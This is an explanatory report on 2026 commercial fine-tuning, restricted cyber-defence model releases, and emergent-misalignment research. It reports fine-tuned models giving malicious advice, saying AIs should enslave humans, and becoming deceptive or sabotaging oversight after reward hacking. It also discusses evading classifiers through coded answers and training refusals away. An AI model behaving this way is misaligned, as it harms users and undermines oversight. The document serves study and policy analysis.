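Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a process that changes the model's weights and also produces new skills for the agent and a new harness, the software around the model. When someone uses the agent, the system can try several models, including OpenAI's, before it answers. This makes the results hard to interpret. Microsoft's human resources department reported that successful task completion rose from 13% to 87%, but some or even most of that improvement may have come from the harness.

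At launch, customers could get Frontier Tuning only through Microsoft's own engineers, who help define the task, set the scoring criteria, run the training and deliver the agent. This probably works as a safeguard, because an engineer who spends weeks on a project would likely notice if the customer was building a tool for fraud. For Copilot Tuning, its related product for office agents, Microsoft promises that no engineer needs to see the customer's data. This protects the customer's privacy but removes a person who might have noticed misuse.

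Microsoft has since made training more widely available. In November it opened a public preview of Programmed Training, in which the customer writes the training procedure and Microsoft supplies the computing power. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reported that customers could apply reinforcement learning to "supported models" using their own data.

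### Who holds the weights

Dobler (2026) reports in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* that a company using MAI Licensed Weights may run the weights only in Azure. According to Maldonado (2026) in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, the customized model runs in the customer's own part of Azure, and Microsoft does not publish the weights. Microsoft plans to start with companies that already work closely with its engineers.

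Microsoft had already tried a looser arrangement. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for others, announced in June that it would hold the weights of Microsoft's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 and let all its customers fine-tune them.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who can train the model | What Microsoft can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Tuning | The customer's controlled environment | Customers in a private preview, with Microsoft's engineers | Whatever its engineers need for the project |
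| MAI Licensed Weights | The customer's part of Azure | Selected companies | Not disclosed |
| MAI-Thinking-1 on Baseten (as planned in June) | Baseten's servers | All Baseten customers | Nothing that customers build, according to Baseten |

Microsoft went furthest with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) that Mayo will own the health model the two are developing together.

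The risk of the weights leaking depends largely on how Microsoft enforces the Azure rule. If the rule exists only in the contract, a licensee's administrator could copy the weights, and so could a thief with the administrator's password. Every new licensee would then be another place from which the weights could leak. MAI-Thinking-1 has roughly a trillion parameters, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch*. At one byte each, they would take up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. If Microsoft instead encrypts the weights so that only approved machines can load them, the risk is much smaller, but the customer probably can't inspect the weights.

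Microsoft doesn't say on its product page which of these it has chosen. It also gives no price or list of forbidden uses, and doesn't say whether it may audit a licensee or require safety tests after tuning. Microsoft's *Azure Customer Solution* forbids customers from simply reselling access to hosted models that Azure sells directly, and a weights license would presumably contain a similar term.

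For many customers, the most important missing term is how long they may keep the model. Baseten's pitch was that customers who fine-tune on a closed developer's own platform can lose their work when the developer deprecates the model. This happened to OpenAI's customers. Microsoft's license solves that problem only if licensees can keep running their version after Microsoft retires the original. Otherwise, it is much closer to an ordinary hosted service than its name suggests.

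### Which safeguards survive tuning

Frontier Tuning protects confidential data in a sensible way. A tuned model inherits the customer's access controls, so only employees who were allowed to see the training documents can use a model trained on them. Without these controls, a model trained on payroll files could repeat their contents to anyone in the company. But the controls don't stop an authorized employee from using the model to cause harm, and they don't preserve the model's refusals.

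The Stack reported that Microsoft had trained MAI-Thinking-1 explicitly for safety, in contrast to models with "guardrails bolted on afterwards". Fine-tuning can weaken trained refusals but leaves separate filters intact, so the model's refusals may be its weak point. Microsoft could require such filters in Azure, but it hasn't said whether licensees may turn them off. On Baseten, it would have had no way to check whether the filters were on.

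In September Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bars its MAI models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). A code like this constrains a customer's version of a model only if someone tests that version after the customer has trained it.

One test before release may not be enough, because it covers only the first version and Microsoft advertises that the Frontier Tuning system keeps learning from each interaction. Microsoft's tool for improving agents, Agent Optimizer, has a better procedure. It never automatically changes an agent in use, and the customer compares each proposed version with the current one before deciding whether to adopt it. Adding safety tests to that comparison would catch many accidental losses of safety.

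Riethmüller asked Microsoft how the system's learning by watching people work would affect data protection, but had received no answer by the time *Microsoft's AI Offensive* was published.

The early projects look fairly safe. EY, an accounting firm, planned to give its tuned agent to 75,000 tax professionals, who are less likely than the general public to ask for help with a poison. A model that only sorts aircraft reports into categories can do little damage even if it no longer refuses harmful requests.

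### What the first customers gained

Four companies supplied results for Microsoft AI's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own*. The usual comparison is GPT-6.1 Sol, which belongs to OpenAI's cheaper Sol line rather than its flagship Astra line.

| Customer | Task | Reported result of the tuned model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Analyzing its 5G network | Better on held-out tests, at one-fiftieth of the cost | GPT-6.1 Sol |
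| Woven by Toyota | Fixing breaches of MISRA, a coding standard for cars | Ready-to-merge fixes in 44% of the cases where the other models' fixes needed human rework, at under a tenth of the cost | Unnamed frontier models |
| Alaska Airlines | Classifying aircraft reports | 91% accuracy, at a fraction of the cost | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Optimizely | Writing code for A/B tests, which compare versions of a web page | 83.6 on Mark-Bench, up from 66.1 before tuning, at about one-fifteenth of the cost per successful result | The untuned model and GPT-6.1 Sol |

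Optimizely's result is the most informative because it includes a score from before tuning. If Mark-Bench is scored out of 100, tuning roughly halved the model's failures. Microsoft doesn't say who made the benchmark or how closely the training tasks resembled it. Most of the saving probably came from the model's low price. If we treat the score as a success rate and assume that tuning didn't change the cost of each attempt, tuning lowered the cost per success by only about 21%. But an untuned model that failed a third of the time might have been too unreliable to use at any price.

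AT&T's fiftyfold saving is harder to interpret because the company gave no result for the untuned version of MAI Code 2 Flash, the small coding model it tuned. The untuned version might already have been good enough. The saving also applies only to standard analysis, since AT&T used the larger MAI Code 2 for more complex work. Alaska Airlines didn't report scores for the untuned model or for GPT-6.1 Sol.

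Toyota's 44% covers only the cases in which the frontier models did badly, and that selection favors any other model. Suppose the frontier models handle 80 of 100 problems without rework, and the tuned model fixes about nine of the remaining 20. If the tuned model fails on ten of the 80 that the frontier models got right, it is slightly worse overall. A second attempt by the same frontier models might also have fixed some of the 20. Still, the result shows that the tuned model is useful alongside the others, and at under a tenth of the cost, Toyota could reasonably try it first.

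All of these numbers come from the seller and customers it chose to feature. The independent experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues tested learning new facts, so they don't show whether a small tuned model can beat an untuned frontier model at a company's own work. To find out, an outside evaluator would need to run both on the same held-out tasks, with a carefully written prompt for the frontier model and the untuned small model as a baseline.

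Microsoft's use of tuned models in its own products is better evidence than the testimonials, because it would lose money if Excel got worse. In June it claimed that its tuned Excel model was comparable to GPT-5.4 and up to ten times more efficient, though the tenfold saving was a projection, according to a footnote to Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* later reported, based on user feedback, that the model was on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks. The model also runs on older, cheaper chips. By July Microsoft was using its own models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). But Microsoft also wanted to depend less on its partners, so it may have accepted slightly worse answers to do so.

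### Why OpenAI and Microsoft could both be right

OpenAI concluded in May that few customers still needed fine-tuning. The two companies' judgments are easier to reconcile if we consider how many requests a customer makes. Suppose a request to a frontier model costs one cent and a tuned small model does the job for a fiftieth of that. A company that makes ten million requests a month would save $98,000, enough to pay several engineers, while one that makes 10,000 would save $98, which wouldn't pay for an hour of one engineer's time.

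Microsoft is selling to the first kind of company, while OpenAI's self-serve platform was open to both. So the evidence that customization is commercially valuable is fairly good for large companies that repeat a narrow task very often, but weak for everyone else. Microsoft itself is a large company with such a task. Dotson reported that it built Decision-1.1, which makes quick routing and classification decisions inside other software, on Gemma 4, a small model from Google.

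### How near the frontier the models stand

Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 in June. The model scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark, a result Microsoft described as comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 six weeks earlier. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* calls MAI-Thinking-1 "medium-sized" and among the strongest in its class, which is a more modest claim than being among the strongest models overall.

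The November models came closer, at least in coding. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 has 98% of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. MAI Code 2 Flash, which AT&T and Toyota tuned, roughly matched GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for its old fine-tuned models. On the day Microsoft announced these models, it also made OpenAI's stronger GPT-6.2 Astra generally available.

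Microsoft may have a better model that it hasn't released. In *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*, Ehsan (2026) reported in October that Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had trained a model that outperformed OpenAI's flagship. Microsoft's published coding comparisons don't support such a strong claim for MAI Code 2.

Microsoft released Code 2 and Code 2 Flash on the same day, and AT&T had a tuned version of Flash almost immediately, so the tunable model's lag within Microsoft's own range is about zero. That figure is misleading because Microsoft's best model was behind OpenAI's. A developer in that position has more to gain from offering customization, since it can't win customers with the strongest general model, and less to fear from what customers might do with a tuned model.

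### Whether a lesser model is enough

Let F be the score of an untuned frontier model on a customer's task, F\* its score after tuning, and S\* the score of a tuned smaller model. A customer who may tune only the smaller model can still choose the better of S\* and F. If tuning the frontier model would have beaten both, the customer loses:

loss = F\* − max(F, S\*)

AT&T, Alaska Airlines and Optimizely all reported that fine-tuned small models performed better than frontier models without fine-tuning. If they are right, customers who can fine-tune a small model lose less when developers don't offer fine-tuning of frontier models. None of the three tested a fine-tuned frontier model, so their results can't show that developers should offer one.

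Optimizely's numbers do limit the possible loss, since a tuned GPT-6.1 Sol could have beaten the tuned small model by at most 16.4 points on a 100-point scale. If the untuned Sol succeeded 80% of the time, and tuning raised that to 100% at no extra cost per attempt, each success would still cost about 12 times as much as with the small model. Few companies would pay that to write A/B tests, though a hospital might for a more accurate diagnosis.

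A lesser model is probably enough for narrow, repetitive work with answers that are easy to check, but harder work may need a more capable one. AT&T used a larger model for its complex analysis, and Suleyman expects the Mayo Clinic's model to reach a level in medicine that general-purpose systems can't match. That is still only a hope, but if it comes true, it will be a much better argument for customizing frontier models than anything AT&T or Toyota has reported.

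Smaller models are not always safer to tune, however. Microsoft's MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which it trained for defensive security work, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Most customers lack Microsoft's data and expertise, and this is only one benchmark. But the result suggests that specialized training can help a cheap model match the most capable ones in one of the fields where misuse is most dangerous. A developer that licenses the weights of a small model should therefore find out how good at hacking a skilled customer could make it, even if its scores on general benchmarks are unremarkable.

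## Restricted frontier releases of 2026

Microsoft lets customers adapt models somewhat behind the frontier. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave selected customers their strongest models, often with some safeguards removed, but the companies made all the changes themselves. Many of these customers were cyber defenders, who look for security flaws to get them fixed before attackers find them. Defenders often have to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and ordinary models tend to refuse to help with this.

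| Release | Who chose the customers | What they received | Change to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | The same model as the public Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview, from June 26 | OpenAI proposed names and the government responded | The ordinary model, before everyone else | None for the preview itself |
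| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | OpenAI | A version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further | OpenAI trained it to refuse less |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 30 | Google | The model, 13 days before the public | Google removed the cybersecurity guardrails |

None of the three companies announced fine-tuning for these customers.

### One Claude model with two sets of filters

In June, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and Anthropic tells the user. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers.

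The customers came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders. It began in April with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

This arrangement saves the developer work, because it has only one set of weights to train and test. It also lets Anthropic lift one restriction at a time. For selected biology researchers, Anthropic planned a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on. Other biology researchers were more restricted, because Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a filter, but that average covers users in all fields.

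The filters performed well in Anthropic's tests. In a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, participants found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the filters on many different requests) in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short trial.

A customer who fine-tuned Fable 5 couldn't train these filters away, because they are outside its weights. That seems to make Fable 5 a better candidate for fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 Turbo was in 2023, although a customer might train the model to answer in a private code that the classifiers can't interpret. The tests Anthropic described used prompts to attack a model that Anthropic had trained, so they are weak evidence of how well the filters would work on a model that a customer had trained to evade them.

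### What a Covered Model requires

Anthropic also began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and future models of similar ability, including traffic through other companies' clouds. The records help it catch attacks spread over many requests that may each look harmless. Anthropic promised not to train on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it.

By September, Anthropic had designated Claude Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", its term for a model subject to these additional policies on data retention, safety review and access wherever a customer uses the model (AWS, 2026). The less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, again had limited access.

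Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring was now close to "potential government visibility" of customers' data. AWS and Anthropic have built a partial remedy, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will keep eligible customers' data in a part of the cloud that the customers control.

Records like these would also help developers oversee fine-tuned models. Microsoft's automated checks on fine-tuned models store much less. A developer offering fine-tuning of a frontier model would probably have to ask its customers to accept terms closer to Anthropic's.

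### Refusals that OpenAI had to train away

OpenAI's program for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, relies more on retraining. In April OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 to make GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could take apart compiled software to look for malware. OpenAI also opened Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified professionals, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026).

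On May 7, the day it announced the end of self-serve fine-tuning, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, another variant that it had trained itself. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the three levels of access differed. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack that exploits a published flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but it wouldn't run the attack against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking the live target and tested it by breaking into a local test server. OpenAI had trained this variant mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

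In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak Red gives them the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack:

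| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's training still made it refuse. Further training raised its compliance rate from 2% to 95%. OpenAI wrote the test and presumably chose requests that ordinary models refuse, so the low figures don't describe everyday security work. But the comparison is good evidence that trained refusals still have a large effect in a 2026 model, and that a developer can remove most of them in one area by further training.

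A hostile customer would try to make the same change through a fine-tuning service. OpenAI had its own staff, data and methods, and a customer would also have to get past its screening, so a customer might not reach 95%. Still, anyone who wants OpenAI to open Sol to fine-tuning has to explain how OpenAI would stop customers from making a weaker imitation of GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. From September 1 it required individual users to log in with a physical security key. This is sensible because a thief who takes over an account gets a model that already refuses very little. If 5,000 people have access and each has a one in a thousand chance of having their account stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one account is stolen that year is over 99%.

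### Government approval in June

A few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable. Anthropic later restored Fable 5.

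There is a case for allowing the less restricted version back first. The danger depends on who has the model as well as how it behaves, and the government could check a small group of companies much more easily than the general public.

The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the government had cleared. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. Human testers were to have two more weeks with the model before its general launch. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 customers and that OpenAI had not publicly named any of them.

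These customers got Sol early with its usual safeguards, so the preview delayed access for everyone else without meeting any special needs. Organizations in a trusted-access program could separately get versions with fewer safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The same article describes a classifier that monitors Sol's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it writes, and pauses a suspicious answer until another model has checked it. Fine-tuning changes those activations, so a classifier built for the original model might work less well on a customer's version. OpenAI would have to retest it before offering fine-tuning of Sol.

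OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and President Trump's June executive order had made early government access to new models voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, which gave it a strong reason to agree. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, but accepted it as the fastest route to a general release.

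Critics objected more strongly. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, without any law or oversight. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. Security experts also criticized the order against Anthropic. Alex Stamos of Stanford, who is also an executive at an AI security company, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis. His claim is sweeping, but AsiaOne also reported criticism from a broad group of technology experts.

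The best argument for a government role is that intelligence agencies may know things about an applicant that OpenAI can't find out, such as whether a respectable-looking firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service. This would justify letting the government object to particular applicants, but not keeping the criteria secret or offering no appeal. Microsoft doesn't publish its criteria for GPT-5 fine-tuning either, but a company it turns away can go to a competitor. If the government applied one list to every developer, a rejected company would have nowhere else to go for a frontier model.

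### Google's 13-day delay

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon only briefly. On September 30 it released the model to members of the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners tools for cyber defense. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported that more than 650 organizations had joined since the program opened in early September. Google chose the members. They and Google's own teams received Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails. Neither Google nor the press reports explained whether removing the guardrails involved retraining.

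*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) gives Google's reasons for restricting the release. Google wanted to release abilities at this level in phases, was still adjusting the guardrails based on testers' feedback, and was strengthening protection against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It was also taking part in the government's voluntary process. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on October 13, as announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

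Thirteen days may be enough to adjust a filter, but it is little time to fix software worldwide. Google reported that Argon had found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world. Zorz noted that Google didn't say whether anyone had patched it. Defenders keep their advantage longer if the unguarded version stays restricted, and Google was adding hundreds more partners to Fairwind when it released the guarded version.

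Google's limits on using Argon ended quickly, but the company still hasn't announced fine-tuning for the model. The reason may be safety, but it could equally be commercial, because Google has offered fine-tuning only for its cheaper Flash models since Gemini 3.

### Defenders outside the programs

Restricted access helps the organizations that receive it, and large ones find it easier to qualify. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. A member may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and must track their use. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team. A small hospital with one IT manager has little chance of meeting these conditions, though criminals may attack it as readily as a bank.

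Some of the benefit still reaches such places. Wiz, a security company, uses Argon to scan critical public infrastructure and fix dangerous weaknesses for free. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals and has set aside $10 million in credits for smaller defenders and open-source security teams, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. When a large company finds a flaw in widely used software, the fix also reaches everyone who installs the update.

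### Developer-made variants and customer fine-tuning

A developer that makes its own variant knows what data it used and what it was trying to change, and it can test the result once on behalf of all customers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch and concluded that it stayed below "Critical", the highest level on its own scale for hacking ability. If each of Fairwind's 650 organizations trained one version of Argon a month, Google would have 7,800 models a year to test.

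Developer testing can also catch side effects that a customer might miss. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark, but it did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks this is because the variant sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol again did best on a harder test of writing attacks under the standard step limit. A company that bought the specialized model without comparing it to Sol could easily assume it was better at everything.

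The same results show the weakness of having one variant for everyone. A team that wants both fewer refusals and long reports has to pick one model or use both. With fine-tuning, it could train GPT-5.6-Cyber on its own past reports. Customers also have to wait for the developer to address their complaints. Security researchers kept getting refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the better variant arrived 95 days after that model's preview began.

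Private tasks are a bigger problem. A bank may have its own programming language, 30 years of internal code and its own rules about which flaws to fix first. OpenAI can't train a general cybersecurity model on that code unless the bank shares it, and the bank wouldn't want other customers to use a model trained on it. Prompts and retrieval can supply only some of this knowledge.

Stronger models may reduce the need for fine-tuning. Anthropic tested several models on unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. The result is impressive, but it covers one company's problem, and Anthropic described shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict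 in this setting. Anthropic also didn't compare Mythos 5 with a version trained on Dyno's data, so we don't know how much fine-tuning would have added.

Google's experience is also mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* reported that Francis DeSouza, Google Cloud's operations chief, saw no need for a separate frontier cybersecurity model because general models had become good at everything. But Google then made specialized versions of its smaller Flash models, beginning with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. When Wiz had models probe live websites without seeing the code, Argon, a stronger general model, beat the specialized Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Greater general ability can evidently make up for missing specialized training, though the smaller model may still be better value for routine scans.

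Developers will make variants only for groups they consider worth the effort. Cyber defenders are numerous, can pay, and have governments' attention. The customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write characters has no comparable program. A developer could train a private variant for one customer, as OpenAI did for Harvey, but few customers could afford that.

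## What outside researchers learn from fine-tuning access

A variant that the developer trains doesn't help researchers study what fine-tuning does to a model. Outsiders paying for commercial services have made several of the main discoveries about fine-tuning, including the 2023 result that it weakens safety training. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit, made another in early 2025 while fine-tuning GPT-4o.

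### An accident with insecure code

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment by researchers who had been testing how much models know about themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. When the researchers asked the trained model to rate its own alignment, meaning how well it fits human values and goals, it gave itself 40 out of 100.

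Betley and colleagues asked a model they had fine-tuned for a napalm recipe, and it refused. But it gave harmful answers to harmless questions. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It also wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations.

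The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is the better guide because, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out, the team chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behavior.

The control conditions are the most convincing part of the study. Copies trained on secure code showed no such effect, and neither did copies trained on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for teaching. The answers in the insecure and educational datasets were identical, as Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, so the code alone can't be the cause. The model may have also learned from the situation, since giving hidden flaws to a user who trusts you is a kind of betrayal, unlike giving them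 to a teacher who asked for them.

The team also compared the model with copies trained to comply with harmful requests. Those copies gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. So emergent misalignment is a different problem from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found.

### Two explanations

Four months later, OpenAI published its own follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, produced broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice answered "Rob a bank." Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made o3-mini broadly misaligned.

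The OpenAI team then analyzed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, called features, that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this account, the bad examples amplify a villainous persona that the model had learned from its original training text.

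Giordani thinks the fine-tuning mostly erodes earlier training. He compared three versions of an open-weight Qwen model. The one trained on insecure code gave a murderous sentence about the same probability as the raw model did before it was trained to be an assistant. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, an Alignment Forum post that repeated the GPT-4o experiment through OpenAI's service, reaches a similar view.

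OpenAI had a version of GPT-4o that it had never trained to refuse, and this version was not broadly malicious, so missing refusals can't be the whole explanation. But OpenAI had still trained it to be helpful, so the comparison doesn't rule out the loss of other assistant training. OpenAI's second follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning had also weakened some features, and that strengthening these again could repair the model. Both explanations are probably partly right.

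Outside researchers could discover the effect in GPT-4o by submitting fine-tuning data and reading the resulting model's answers, but only OpenAI could examine the model's internals to explain it. Giordani needed a model with open weights to study the mechanism.

### The risk to ordinary customers

Few customers would deliberately train a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. But a software company might train one on its own old code without knowing how many flaws it contains, and a clinic might train one on advice that has since turned out to be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and customers are less likely to notice subtle errors.

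The same researchers also found limits to the danger. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples, the result depended on the share that was incorrect. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The risk therefore seems small for a customer whose records are mostly correct. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs separate attention because a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though it didn't become broadly malicious.

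A provider's safety test could easily miss the problem. Betley and colleagues' model refused to explain napalm, so it might have passed a test made up of openly harmful requests. The provider also has to ask ordinary questions and check for malicious answers.

There are easy ways to reduce the damage. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% on its test. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often avoided the problem. OpenAI's service didn't give customers the intermediate copies of the model needed to do this, so the researchers instead trained GPT-4o with much smaller adjustments to its weights. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the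 performance on the task. A provider could make such settings the default.

The researchers' conclusion that emergent misalignment is "preventable" is too strong. When they trained models on reckless medical advice, stopping early never both avoided the misalignment and kept 90% of what the models had learned. They suspect this is because reckless medical advice is so close to the harms their test measures.

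### What researchers and auditors ask for

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divide access into five types:

- **Sampling:** sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with the probabilities of each token.
- **Fine-tuning:** training the model further, by supervised or reinforcement learning or with a loss function of the researcher's own.
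- **Inspecting:** looking at the weights and at the model's internal activity.
- **Modifying:** changing these while the model runs, for example by switching off one part to see what it did.
- **Background material:** information about the training data, copies saved during training, and sets of related models.

One study reviewed 66 safety papers and included interviews with 12 researchers. Nearly three-quarters of the papers on alignment involved fine-tuning, yet none of the 19 studied a model through a developer's commercial interface. Eleven used models that the researchers or their organizations had built, and eight used openly available ones. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they took on. One of them studied how models respond to fine-tuning and essentially couldn't do a project without a practical way to fine-tune the model.

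Bucknall and Trager propose a "research API", a service that would let trusted researchers fine-tune a developer's models and learn how the training works. They also want developers to keep old versions available so that others can repeat the experiments.

Fine-tuning also helps auditors find out whether a model that does badly on a hacking test lacks the skill or has it but doesn't show it. Prompting is a poor way to tell because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. If a short training run on similar tasks raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning therefore gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do. The paper places fine-tuning in the middle of three levels of access,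 above "black-box" prompting and below full access to the model's internals.

Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable to auditors when customers can also fine-tune the model, because auditors ought to test the models customers could make. By that reasoning, a developer that stops selling fine-tuning weakens one argument for giving it to auditors, though the argument about hidden abilities still applies.

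Giving auditors fine-tuning access is risky for the developer. If a dataset that an auditor used to remove refusals leaked, it would help attackers, and a dishonest auditor could misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving auditors temporary accounts and having them sign confidentiality agreements. This seems right for a handful of known organizations. Time is a more practical obstacle. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is hardly enough to design a fine-tuning experiment, run it and check the result.

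*Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay that favors more outside access, ranks fine-tuning last of five possible gaps between insiders and outsiders because it holds that developers already train their models well for the kinds of work that outsiders also do. A reply argues that fine-tuning matters much more for studying AI itself than for using AI to speed up research. Betley and colleagues' work supports the reply. A better GPT-4o might have helped them write code faster, but they had to fine-tune GPT-4o to learn how training on insecure code changes it.

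### Programs open in late 2026

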